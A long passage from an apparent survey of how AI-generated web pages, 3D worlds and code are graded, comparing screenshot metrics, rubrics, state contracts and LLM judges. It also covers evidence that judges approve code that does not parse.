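Some developers ask a model that can read images for a single rating of how similar the two screenshots are. The prompt in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes both images and requests a score from 0 to 100. *PrismaCoder* reports that an older model, VinciCoder-7B, averages 76.6 on the five automatic measures but gets 42.3 from an LLM judge. Both methods rank VinciCoder-7B above the same two models, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

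### Layout and style in WebRenderBench

A browser knows the exact position, size and style of everything it draws, so a grader doesn't have to detect these in a screenshot. Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *WebRenderBench*, use this information to grade copies of pages from company websites. Their grader pairs elements whose text is more than 80% similar, and uses position and size to pair elements without text. It then computes three scores:

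| Score | What it compares | Paragraph 10 pixels too low | Price of $19.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDA (layout) | Position of each paired element | 0.975 for the paragraph, or 0 if it enters another zone | No loss |
| GDA (grouping) | Number of elements that line up with each element | No loss, unless the move changes a count | No loss |
| SDA (style) | Text colour, background colour, font size and rounding of corners | No loss | No loss |

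For RDA, the grader first checks whether each element is in the same broad zone of both pages, such as the top left or the centre. If it isn't, the pair scores zero. Otherwise the score is

(1 − horizontal shift / half the page width) × (1 − vertical shift / half the page height)

For the moved paragraph, this is 1 × (1 − 10/400), or 0.975. GDA is all or nothing for each group, so a menu with nine of its ten links gets no credit for the number of links. Repeated items have less weight so that a long list doesn't dominate the score.

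The three scores cover misplaced elements, missing or extra ones, and incorrect styling, but not wrong text. The penalty for a wrong digit in a price depends on how long the price is. The grader pairs $19.99 with $49.99 because they share five of six characters, and it doesn't compare their text again. It probably wouldn't pair $5 with $9, because their similarity is too low.

These scores take little compute, so Lai and colleagues also used them as a training reward. They trained two copies of a small model, one with this reward and the other with a reward for overlap with the target's source code. On the simplest pages, the first copy scored 33.1 on RDA and the second 15.9. The gap is partly because only the first copy had trained on RDA, but the difference in layout was real, and CLIP did not detect it. On a somewhat wider range of pages, the two copies' CLIP scores were 72.35 and 72.33.

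### Comparing trees

HTML elements are nested inside one another, so they form a tree. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and changes of label that turn one tree into another. TreeBLEU, a measure used in *WebCode2M* (2024), instead treats each element and its direct children as a unit. It is the share of the target's units that also appear in the copy:

TreeBLEU = |S(target) ∩ S(copy)| / |S(target)|

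where S is the set of such units in a page.

Suppose the body of the target page contains a `div`, which holds a paragraph and a price. The copy uses a `section` instead of the `div` and looks exactly the same. The tree edit distance is only 1, but TreeBLEU is 0 because the `div` belongs to both of the target's units, once as a child of the body and once as a parent. A copy with the moved paragraph or the wrong price may have the same tree as the target, and would then get full marks unless the measure also compares text.

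Tree measures are more useful for judging whether a developer could maintain the code. A page that fixes every element at exact coordinates may match the screenshot perfectly but display badly on a phone. A single reference tree is still only a rough guide, because other trees may be just as easy to maintain.

### Checking that the page renders

A grader that compares screenshots can first reject any page that fails to render. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a check in *ReLook* while training models to write web pages from text descriptions. They took three screenshots over about two seconds and gave no reward if any was invalid. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80% during training.

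Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering*, credit the check with this increase, but Li and colleagues credit an instruction they added to every prompt, telling the model to write code that a browser could render. They used both, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. When they tested the check separately, adding it raised the model's score on a benchmark of visual tasks from 24.89 to 25.84 out of 100.

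This check can reject a good page that loads too slowly. It can also accept a blank page, unless it specifically looks for one.

### Pages that look right but don't work

A screenshot of a search box doesn't show whether the search works. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested both appearance and function on 103 pages from real websites. Its benchmark, WebIGBench, gives the model a series of screenshots from a task such as searching for a product and filtering the results. The model has to write a page on which the same actions work.

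An AI agent then attempts the task on the new page, using up to twice as many steps as the original took. A language model pairs the agent's steps with the original ones, and the grader compares the screenshots for each pair. Here are some of the results:

| Model | CLIP, completed steps only | CLIP, all steps | Steps completed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.785 | 0.589 | 75% | 52% |
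| Grok-4 | 0.727 | 0.348 | 49% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 0.712 | 0.402 | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-5, with a written list of the actions | 0.700 | 0.544 | 79% | 60% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize this study as showing that pages with CLIP scores of 0.71 to 0.79 succeed on only 20% to 52% of their interactions. In the original paper, the range is 23% to 52% and refers to whole tasks. Models completed 47% to 75% of the individual steps.

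Wu and colleagues conclude that their benchmark exposes pages that look right but don't work. The CLIP scores are weak evidence that the pages look right. They leave out every step the agent didn't complete, and they fall to between 0.34 and 0.59 when those steps are counted. Even 0.79 is not high, since the worst method in *Design2Code* got 0.78. The two benchmarks prepare their screenshots differently, so the comparison is only rough, but many of these pages probably didn't look right either.

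The results for GPT-5 are better evidence that a page's function can improve without its appearance improving. When Wu and colleagues added a written list of the actions to the prompt, the share of tasks completed nearly doubled, but the CLIP score for completed steps fell slightly. The score for all steps rose, but it also depends on how far the agent gets. Comparing only the screenshots of completed steps would not have revealed the improvement.

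An agent can also fail a page that works. In 45% of the failures that Wu and colleagues classified, a required element was missing or the agent couldn't locate it. In another 6%, a pop-up such as a cookie notice blocked the agent, and some of those pop-ups may have been faithful copies of the original. Pairing steps seems more reliable, because different language models made the same decision on about 90% of steps.

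*IWR-Bench* (2025) replays a fixed list of actions instead, and a model judges screenshots taken before and after each one. This makes the test easier to repeat, but it could reject a working page that requires a slightly different sequence of clicks.

### Rubrics and agents that test the page

Several benchmarks from 2026 replace a single similarity score with a list of separate checks. In WebVR, a model rebuilds a page from a video, and a judge answers yes-or-no questions about the result, such as whether a button exists or an animation starts when the mouse passes over it. The score is the share of criteria met, and according to Zhang and colleagues, it agrees with human preferences 96% of the time. Their summaries of WebIGBench and ReLook both differ from the original papers, so this figure is worth checking against the WebVR paper. Even a judge that agrees with people's preferences may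 miss a wrong price if people tend to overlook such details.

A criterion such as "the price is $49.99" would catch the mistake on our shop page, and the moved paragraph would meet any reasonable layout criterion. But if the rubric has 50 equally weighted criteria, the page with the wrong price still scores 98%.

Vision2Code, which covers web pages and other kinds of images, limits the total score if the page does badly in the most heavily weighted category of meaning. If the price belongs to that category, good layout can't make up for getting it wrong. Whoever writes the rubric still has to decide that the price matters more than the paragraph. Zhang and colleagues report that rubrics written for each dataset matched human ratings markedly better than a general rubric or embedding similarity did.

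Vision2Web tests whole websites with an agent that follows a planned series of checks, some for function and others for appearance. It tests unrelated features in separate runs, so a broken login page doesn't stop the agent from testing product search. It combines checks that need the same preparation, such as putting an item in the basket. The plan limits what the agent does, which makes its verdicts easier to reproduce.

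*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more freedom. The agent opens the new site in a real browser, explores it and writes its own tests as it goes. This may reveal faults that nobody thought to list in advance, but two runs can test different things and give different scores. Some of the sites have no target image, a problem discussed in the next section.

WebCompass also has tasks in which a model edits or repairs an existing page. An LLM judge grades these against a checklist, using the changed code and screenshots from before and after the change. To create a repair task, a language model adds a fault to a working page, such as two overlapping pieces of text. The benchmark therefore records the exact change that would undo the fault. Lei and colleagues describe this change as a uniquely correct solution, but a developer could also fix the overlap by moving either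 piece of text, using a smaller font or making the page section taller. A checklist can accept all of these repairs, while an exact comparison with the recorded change would accept only one.

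## Interactive 3D worlds: judging a program that has no reference

A prompt can ask for a 3D world with forests, rivers and weather without specifying where any of the trees go. There is no single correct version, so a grader can't score the result by its similarity to a target image, which is how most graders score copied web pages.

*WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) gives every model the same prompt of about 2,000 words, which doesn't mention grading. It asks for one web page that uses Three.js, a library for drawing 3D graphics in a browser, to show a floating island made of voxels, or small cubes. The island needs ten biomes, such as a desert, a jungle and a volcano. The prompt describes their positions only in relation to each other; for example, the swamp lies on the far side of the jungle. Rivers have to flow, and day, night and the four seasons have to follow one another.

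One misplaced bracket can stop such a page from loading, and the model would then lose the whole score because the grader would have no island to judge. WorldBench therefore runs a validity pre-check before grading, which checks the syntax and loads the page in a browser. If either step produces an error, the model gets the error message and can make small changes to its file, for up to five rounds. The model gets no picture or score during these repairs, so it can't adjust the island to suit the grader.

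### 280 points in small items

The grader adds up many small items:

| Part | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The island consists of cubes and floats in a void | 40 | Code, and a search for visual defects |
| All ten biomes exist and are in the right places | 20 | A model's reading of the layout code |
| Each biome has the right contents | 100 | Code and pictures |
| Things move and behave physically | 100 | Code, pictures and changes in pixels |
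| Day, night and seasons | 20 | Code and changes in pixels |

For the contents, each biome has 10 points to divide among its items, such as cacti in the desert. Half of an item's points depend on the code and half on what the running world shows:

points earned = p · (½c + ½v)

Here p is the item's value, c is 1 if an LLM judge finds the code that builds the item, and v is 1 if a judge sees the item in a picture of that biome. These three items come from the world that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote:

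| Item | Code | Picture | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rock in the highlands | Found | Seen | 1.11 of 1.11 |
| Mist in the highlands | Found | Not seen | 0.56 of 1.11 |
| Meltwater stream in the mountains | Not found | Seen | 0.83 of 1.67 |

The stream deserved full credit. The program draws it from a list of river coordinates with no mention of the mountains, so the judge didn't connect that code with the item. The mist got half credit, which is too much if it never appears and too little if the camera missed it.

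The points for an item that has to move, such as rain, are divided among four checks. Its appearance is checked in the code and in the pictures, and its motion is checked in the code and in the pixels. A program loses points if either its code or the pictures contain a feature in the wrong biome, such as a palm in the desert.

### Simpler judges that failed

Bakshi first built simpler judges, and replaced each one after it failed on real worlds:

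| Simpler judge | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Search the code for keywords | A one-line file that only defined constants with names like `pine` and `lava` got 10 out of 10, as did every real world |
| Search for 83 patterns typical of voxel code | 43 of the patterns matched only one model's file, and renaming variables changed scores by up to 14 points out of 38 |
| Accept any code the judge quotes | The judge got a world credit for palm trees by quoting a line that wasn't in the file |
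| Ask a model if a picture shows the swamp | It said yes to all 30 pictures, including one of a volcano |
| Ask a model if the lighting changes | It called four pictures identical, although one was about three times as bright as the others |

The judge still has to quote the code that builds each item, but a script now looks for the quoted lines in the file. An early version of this check rejected real code that the judge had shortened or joined onto one line, and one score fell from 14 to 8. In the current version, a model can repair a bad quote by choosing line numbers, and the script copies those lines from the file, so the model can't invent code, though it can still choose the wrong lines. With this repair step, the score rose to 13.

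To get close views, an agent clicks on the island's legend and moves the camera, taking up to eight steps per biome. The grader retakes each of the agent's pictures with the legend hidden, shuffles them, and asks another model which biome each one shows. It uses a close view only if the answer matches the biome the agent was looking for.

To test for motion, the grader holds the camera still and takes four pictures two seconds apart, then zooms out and takes three more. The judge reported falling rain in the jungles of two worlds. In one, 38.4% of the pixels changed between pictures. In the other, none changed, so the grader gave no points for motion. Comparing pixels can show that nothing moved, but when pixels do change, the judge still has to decide whether they show rain or a passing cloud.

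The grader checks seasons similarly. A model edits a copy of the page so that the grader can set the date and time, and the grader measures how much the colours shift from spring. In Claude's world the judge found no difference between the seasons, but the shifts were 0.019, 0.035 and 0.024, all above the threshold of 0.015. The grader uses the measurement instead of the judge's verdict, so the world gets the points. A visitor to the island might still agree with the judge, since a shift just above the threshold could be too small to notice.

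### Code and pictures disagree on a third of the items

Bakshi graded one world each from Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3. Each world had 73 required contents, or 365 in total:

| | Seen in a picture | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Code found | 184 | 105 |
| Code not found | 10 | 66 |

The code and the pictures lead to different verdicts on 115 items (32%). A judge that only read the code would credit 79% of the items, while one that only looked at the pictures would credit 53%.

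Some of the 105 items that are in the code but not in any picture probably do exist in their worlds. Grok's world, the one where the agent got a confirmed close view of only five of the ten biomes, had the most disagreement (41%). Camera choice matters in the other worlds too. Across all five worlds, the judge saw 42 items only in close views, including 12 animals, and 26 only in wide views, including river mouths and mist.

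### Removing features to test the judge

To find out which kind of evidence was right when they disagreed, Bakshi removed five features from a copy of Claude's world and graded it again. Each feature had earned full marks before and should now have scored zero. Bakshi deleted the code for the flowers but left the code for the other four in the file. Nothing called the functions for the cacti, mangrove roots and palms any more, and the blizzard's code would run only under a condition that is never true.

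| Removed feature | Value | Code only | Wide pictures only | Combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Flowers | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cacti | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mangrove roots | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Palms | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Total | 7.11 | 5.44 | 1.67 | 3.55 |

The judge that read only the code gave full credit to four of the five missing features. The combined judge awarded about a third fewer points, 3.55 instead of 5.44. It still gave the blizzard full credit, because it quoted the disabled line of code and counted ordinary snowfall as a blizzard.

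The judge that saw only wide pictures did best, but this test favours a strict judge. The correct answer is always "absent", so a judge that never credited anything would get a perfect score. In the notation of the first section, the test measures false accepts (a) but not false rejects (r).

The scoring formula also limits how well the combined judge can do, because code that never runs earns half marks whenever the judge quotes it. A rule that required both code and a picture would have kept only 1.67 points here, but it would have removed the half marks from all 115 disputed items, including real features that the camera missed. Bakshi suggests checking instead that the quoted code is reachable when the program runs. That would deal with the cacti, roots and palms without penalizing real features that are hard to photograph.

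Five removals in one world are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. The judge also changed its verdict on 7 of 32 unaltered items. The test doesn't show how often models leave this kind of unused code in their own worlds.

The same method has worked better than might be expected on class diagrams, which show the kinds of things a software system deals with and how they are related. Several different diagrams can fit one written description. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) introduced known faults into diagrams, for example by removing a class, and counted how many each of six LLM judges reported. The judges that did well on this test were largely those that did well when experts checked their criticisms by hand. The experts initially agreed on only 65% of the criticisms, so their opinion wasn't a very firm standard either.

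Someone has to check that a removal really creates a fault. Removing a class that a diagram doesn't need, for example, improves the diagram. Bakshi had a similar problem with a sixth feature, the volcano's ash. The judge correctly kept crediting this feature after the ash was removed, because the item also accepts other particles from an eruption and the volcano was still throwing out lava.

### One prompt and five worlds

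The final scores out of 280 were 210.79 for Claude, 199.73 for GPT-6 Astra, 191.36 for Kimi, 187.78 for Grok and 149.00 for Gemini. Bakshi treats gaps of a few points as ties. Gemini is much further behind, but each model wrote only one world, so its low score could also be the result of an unlucky attempt.

One person designed the prompt, the items and the judge, and nobody compared the scores with human opinions. The judge models all come from Google, whose Gemini was also graded. Gemini came last, so favouritism seems unlikely, but only a second set of judges could rule it out.

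Some parts of the grader make obvious errors. The search for visual defects flagged clouds, volcanic ash and floating rocks in two wide views of Claude's world, although the prompt asks for all three. When Bakshi checked the model that reads the layout code against the actual maps of four worlds, it was right about 61 of 76 pairs of biomes. Most of its mistakes were missed borders, which can lower a world's score even when the layout is correct.

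### Programs that report their own state

*WorldCoder-Bench* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by requiring each program to report its internal state. Each of its 2,026 tasks also requires a Three.js page, but is narrower than building a whole island and lists the variables the page must expose.

One task is to build a basketball game. The player holds the space bar to charge a throw's power from 0 to 20 over two seconds, sets the angle, and presses Enter. The prompt lists 14 variables that the page must store in the object `window.__3D_STATE__`, including `power`, `shots`, `score` and `ballPosition`. The grader performs a fixed series of actions in the game and reads the object before and after each one. It checks the changes against a contract, a hidden list of conditions that experts wrote for the task. A contract for this game could require `power` to be about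 10 after one second of charging, and `shots` to rise by 1 after a throw.

To test the contracts, the team broke working programs, for instance by changing a physical constant. If a broken program still passed, they revised the checks or dropped the task. WorldBench's removal test is similar, but it tests an LLM judge instead of a contract.

GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, scored 27.8% on the 205 tasks of the difficult main set and 42.1% on a broader set. Crashes explain some of the low scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pages crashed on 42.4% of the main tasks, so a repair loop like the one in WorldBench might have raised its score considerably.

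Lu and colleagues also compared other graders with the contracts on 1,434 generated worlds. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was −0.07 for a model that judged screenshots and 0.11 for an agent that could try the page and read its code. The agent also passed 45.6% of the worlds that had met less than 30% of their contracts.

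Bakshi cites this result as showing that screenshot judging is unrelated to the ground truth, but the result compares it with the contracts, which aren't an independent measure of correctness. A screenshot can't show whether pressing Enter adds a shot, so a low correlation is unsurprising for tasks that depend on such behavior. The low correlation shows that screenshots can't replace the contracts, but a screenshot judge may still judge appearance well.

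### Do contracts change the task?

Checking a program against a contract always produces the same result for the same state, and anyone who has the contract can see exactly why a program failed. No LLM judge in this section offers that. But the program must also use the contract's variable names, which a player would never notice. If the basketball game works perfectly but stores the charge as `shotPower` instead of `power`, it fails every check on that variable.

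Lu and colleagues diagnosed 596 cases in which a program passed none of the checks on what its actions did. Wrong variable names or types accounted for 42.8% of the diagnoses, and actions that didn't affect the reported state for another 40.8%. The failures are fair in that the prompt lists the required names, but they still mix the ability to build a world with the ability to follow a naming scheme.

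To measure how much the interface matters, Lu and colleagues added the object to pages that had left it out. Average scores rose only from 18.2% to 20.1% for Kimi K2.5 and from 17.5% to 18.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is good evidence that leaving out the object wasn't the main problem. We can learn little from this about `shotPower`, because the experiment didn't correct wrong names in objects that were present.

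A program that shows nothing can also pass its contract, because the page reports its own state and can raise `particleCount` to 100 without drawing any particles. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that passing the state checks doesn't prove that anything appears on screen, and that pictures are also needed.

For the voxel island, Bakshi argues that nobody can specify in advance a variable for "autumn looks different from spring", and that asking for an interface would change what the benchmark measures. The argument is convincing for seasons but weaker for placement. The prompt could ask each page to expose a map of its biomes, and a short program could then check every border exactly. The model that read the code got 15 of 76 pairs wrong. However, asking for a map would hint at building the island from a labelled grid, and the check would be unreliable if a page's map didn't match the island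 it draws.

The contract approach also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Lu and colleagues started with over 10,000 candidate tasks and discarded those that were vague, trivial or impossible for them to turn into repeatable checks. They would probably have discarded a request for a floating island that should "feel alive".

*Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in 15 tasks that ask for an open world in Unreal Engine. The prompt specifies which objects the world must contain and what the player can do with them. The grader rebuilds the project with its own observer, which moves a character through the world and records what changes. The observer first tests single mechanisms, then whether a player can complete a whole activity without teleporting or resetting. Appearance is judged from rendered views.

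The 165 submitted worlds averaged 83 out of 100 on tests of single mechanisms, but only 30 on tests of lasting changes and complete activities. A grader that tried each door and lever separately would have missed most of these failures. Lin and colleagues found good agreement between their scores and human rankings, but they compared the two only for objects and still scenes with a reference image, not for the open worlds.

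### Code where possible, narrow questions elsewhere

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) have a general rule for *Agents' Last Exam*, which covers many kinds of professional work besides 3D graphics. If code can check the files, numbers, shapes or behaviour that an agent produces, code has to do the grading. They give three reasons:

- Judge models change between releases, which could silently change the ranking of agents.
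- A question like "does this look right?" is too vague to separate a correct result from a nearly correct one.
- Anyone with the saved output can rerun a code-based check at no cost.

Code grades 93.2% of the task types in the public collection. For the rest, mostly images and video, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers. One such task is to rebuild an existing game in a program called RPG Maker XP. The model first checks whether the screenshot has an orange circle in the corner of the window, which identifies the program. Later it checks whether the map layout and the player's status match the original.

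Some of the questions are broader. One is whether an animated character's poses look natural enough to pass, so the model has to decide how natural they need to be.

The rule also excludes tasks like the voxel island. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task to reject, because nothing about the result can be checked objectively. Rebuilding an existing game is acceptable because the original serves as a reference. The rule makes grades more reliable, but a benchmark that follows it can't measure how well a model designs a game of its own.

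A narrow question can also be unreliable. "Does this show the swamp?" is a yes-or-no question about a single feature, but the model in WorldBench answered yes 30 times out of 30. Many of the questions in *Agents' Last Exam* put a reference image beside the agent's, so the model can compare the two. WorldBench has no reference image, so its prompt has the model name the biome without suggesting an answer.

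## Language models that judge code without running it

The judges of 3D worlds could look at a running program. Many LLM judges read only the code, because running it requires tests and a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. By August 2025, He and colleagues had found 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, 27 of which covered generated code.

A language model that judges code without running it can approve code that can't run. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, noticed this while repeating an earlier evaluation.

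### A stray bracket in most of the answers

The evaluation has 421 short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from a similar collection called MBPP. Fetanat compared three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. One was the base model. The other two had further reinforcement learning, one with rewards for passing tests and the other with rewards for an LLM judge's approval.

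In the first run, each version wrote 32 answers per problem. For the second run, Fetanat downloaded the released versions and had each write 128 new answers per problem on different hardware.

| Version | Answers that don't parse, first run | Second run | Judge's pass@32, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.39% | 0.40% | 95.96% | 96.10% |
| Trained on test results | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.72% | 92.70% |
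| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.67% | 93.95% |

Most of the trained versions' new answers were not valid Python, but their scores from the judge fell by only about three points. Nearly all the invalid answers had a closing bracket that didn't match any opening bracket, as in this line:

```
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

Python refuses to run any part of a program that contains such a line.

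The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. Its prompt contained the problem, a reference solution and the answer to be graded, and it had to reply with a single 1 or 0, without reasoning. It approved 60.56% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers and 83.35% of the valid ones. Because there were twice as many invalid answers as valid ones, they made up more than half of its approvals.

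To isolate the effect of the extra bracket, Fetanat added one to almost all of the base model's answers. The judge had approved 84.1% of these answers before the change and still approved 60.2% afterwards. The prompt asked whether the answer was correct, and an answer with an extra bracket is incorrect, although a human reviewer might also overlook the bracket or forgive it because the intention is clear.

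A larger judge is not always stricter. The weaker 7-billion-parameter Qwen model approved only 30.4% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers, and its pass@32 for that version was about 16 points lower than in the first run.

The cause of the damage is unknown. Both trained versions wrote valid code in the first run, so the training alone doesn't explain it. The released files may have been corrupted or loaded incorrectly, but nobody kept the records needed to find out. Both damaged versions came from the same project, so they count as one incident and can't show how often such failures happen. The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026.

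### Why more attempts hide the damage

Fetanat graded the second run in three ways: by the judge alone, by the judge plus a syntax check, and by running the tests. Here are the results for the base model and the judge-trained version:

| Grader | Attempts per problem | Base model | Judge-trained version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 | 84.12% | 68.10% | 16.0 |
| Judge | 128 | 97.15% | 96.44% | 0.7 |
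| Judge plus syntax check | 1 | 83.92% | 27.59% | 56.3 |
| Judge plus syntax check | 128 | 97.15% | 66.51% | 30.6 |
| Execution | 1 | 33.74% | 11.42% | 22.3 |
| Execution | 128 | 44.18% | 28.27% | 15.9 |

The judge gives the damaged version a clearly lower score with one attempt, but with 128 attempts the gap is so small that it could be due to chance.

This happens because one mistaken approval is enough for a pass under pass@k. If its verdicts were independent, a judge that approves 60.56% of invalid answers would approve at least one of four invalid answers about 98% of the time (1 − 0.3944⁴). With 128 attempts, it has many more chances to make that mistake.

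Each version wrote exactly 128 answers per problem, so pass@128 is the share of problems with at least one passing answer. For the judge-trained version, the judge approved at least one answer on 406 of the 421 problems. None of the approved answers parsed on 126 of those, leaving 280 with an approved answer that did. An answer passed the tests on 119 problems.

### What a syntax check can and can't show

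A syntax check takes almost no time and doesn't require tests or running the code. In this incident, an alarm with its threshold set anywhere between 1% and 50% invalid code would have flagged both damaged versions but not the base model.

The syntax check can't reject a correct program if the grader first separates the code from the rest of the model's response. As expected, none of the 70,239 invalid answers from the three versions passed the tests, since Python has to parse a program before running it. But when Fetanat parsed whole responses from the judge-trained version, including the marks around the code, only 0.04% were valid, compared with 33.10% for the code alone.

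Passing the check says very little about correctness. A function that should add two numbers but subtracts them will parse perfectly well.

Adding the syntax check to the judge doesn't always reveal damage either. In another part of the bracket experiment, Fetanat added brackets to about 60% of the base model's answers, chosen at random. Pass@32 fell by 0.24 points when scored by the judge alone, from 96.0% to 94.8% with the syntax check added, and from 42.8% to 41.1% when scored by execution. Almost every problem still had some undamaged answers, so even running the code barely revealed the change. The damage in the judge-trained version was more concentrated, leaving 105 problems without a single valid answer.

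Fetanat therefore recommends reporting any judge's score together with the share of answers that parse. In the bracket experiment, that share fell from 99.5% to 39.9%.

### The tests rejected correct answers too

The judge's pass@128 for the base model was 53 points higher than the pass@128 measured by execution. Flaws in the tests probably caused most of that gap, so the execution scores are not a reliable ground truth.

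The MBPP prompts don't include the name of the function that the tests call. If the task is to write a function that finds the items two lists have in common, and the tests call `similar_elements`, a correct function named `common_items` fails, just as correct patches failed in SWE-bench when they didn't define `get_annotation`.

Fetanat had the base model answer the MBPP problems again with the names supplied in the prompts. Its pass@128 rose from 12.45% to 79.38%, or from 32 to 204 of the 257 problems. The model had already solved 154 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so the combined total would be 358 of 421, or 85%, compared with 97% according to the judge. That would shrink the gap from 53 points to about 12. This is a rough estimate because the new prompts produced new answers.

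The 28.27% for the judge-trained version is presumably too low for the same reason, but Fetanat doesn't report a rerun for it. The main finding still holds, because an answer that doesn't parse is wrong whatever its function is called.

### How often judges agree with tests

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues gave eight models only a task description and a function to judge, without the kind of reference solution that Fetanat's judge was given. They used 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models, and compared each verdict with the test results.

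The researchers first dropped 59 of the 460 problems because the reference solution failed the problem's own tests, and another 27 because a function that was empty or just returned a fixed value passed the tests.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but its agreement with the tests was only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. In the notation of the first section:

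| Language | False-reject rate r | False-accept rate a | Reported scores for models with true rates of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.28 | 0.50 | 58.8% and 63.2% |
| Python | 0.54 | 0.35 | 39.4% and 41.6% |

The last column uses that section's formula for the reported pass rate. A true difference of 20 points shrinks to about four points in Java and two in Python. Correcting for this would mean dividing the reported difference by 0.22 for Java or 0.11 for Python, so the result would be unreliable.

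The error rates also depend on who wrote the code. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java solutions, although all of them passed the tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code may look less natural to a language model. For code written by each of the eight models, GPT-4-turbo approved more functions than actually passed the tests. These errors run in opposite directions, so a single correction can't fix both.

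In a sample of mistakes from all eight judges, the most common cause of false rejects (33%) was a fault the judge invented, such as criticizing a line that wasn't in the function. The most common cause of false accepts (37%) was a bug the judge missed. Another 27% of false accepts came from ambiguous instructions, which it would be harsh to count against the judge.

### Small changes to correct code

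If a judge understands a function, it should notice a planted bug and ignore a harmless rewrite. Crupi and colleagues tested this on 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had approved. For each function, they made one copy with a small bug and another that behaved like the original but was written differently, for example with a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop.

Both judges rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. Some of their success with the bugs may therefore come from a tendency to reject anything unusual. GPT-4-turbo still rejected buggy copies far more often than harmless ones, so its verdicts must have depended partly on what the code does.

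In experiments on HumanEval-X, which extends HumanEval to several programming languages, however, large language models judged model-written code well but couldn't tell correct solutions from copies with one tiny mutation. The type of mutation may matter, since some automatic changes make code look odd and others are hard to notice.

*AXIOM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used altered programs to test finer judgments. It scored 1,962 programs from 0 to 5 according to how much work each would need before release. Judges were good at ranking the programs, but they often reported flaws that weren't there and couldn't reliably distinguish programs that needed small fixes from those that needed large ones. Judges that worked in several steps gave less consistent scores than simple ones.

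### Choosing between two programs

A judge can also compare two programs instead of grading one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong according to LiveCodeBench, so a judge that guessed would be correct about 50% of the time. The pairs cover writing code, repairing code and predicting the output for a test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 26 judges, averaging 82.12%. Models that answered without a long reasoning phase scored below 60%. Fetanat's judge had to answer immediately, so a judge that reasoned first might have noticed more of the brackets.

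Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Some tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Jiang and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results so that this bias favours neither answer, though this doubles the number of judgements needed.

Ten models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. About half the pairs ended in a tie, and in those the scores couldn't identify the correct program. Asking the judge to choose between the two programs avoids ties, but it can't produce the pass rate a benchmark usually needs, because the judge picks a winner even when both programs are wrong.

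Judges were slightly more accurate when they saw comments and explanations with the code. On average, they were right 69.3% of the time on code without comments, 70.3% on code with comments, and 71.4% when they saw the model's whole response. But a confident explanation of wrong code could also mislead a judge. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that judges stayed biased even when the prompt told them to write test cases before scoring.

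### Agreeing with people about helpfulness

A language-model judge can agree with people and still be a poor guide to correctness if those people were judging something else. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in missing code on 1,800 tasks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each completion from 0 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness.

Three annotators scored 450 completions to check the judge. The correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' average scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two differed by more than two points in 50 cases. The judge's score was too high in 31 of these, including 19 with subtle logical errors, such as stopping a loop one step early. In the other 12, the judge, unlike the annotators, gave credit for code that nobody had asked for.

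The judge's ranking of models was very different from the ranking by tests:

| Model | Passed the tests | Judge's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |

Kumarappan and colleagues reasonably explain that helpful code can fail a test and working code can be unhelpful, but this doesn't easily account for Mistral's C# results. The judge gave Mistral 9.26 for C#, yet none of its completions passed the tests, and their average similarity to the reference code was 0.00, which suggests that they were empty or garbled. If the judge scored the same completions that were tested, it missed a serious failure, much like Fetanat's judge.

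### Judging the output instead

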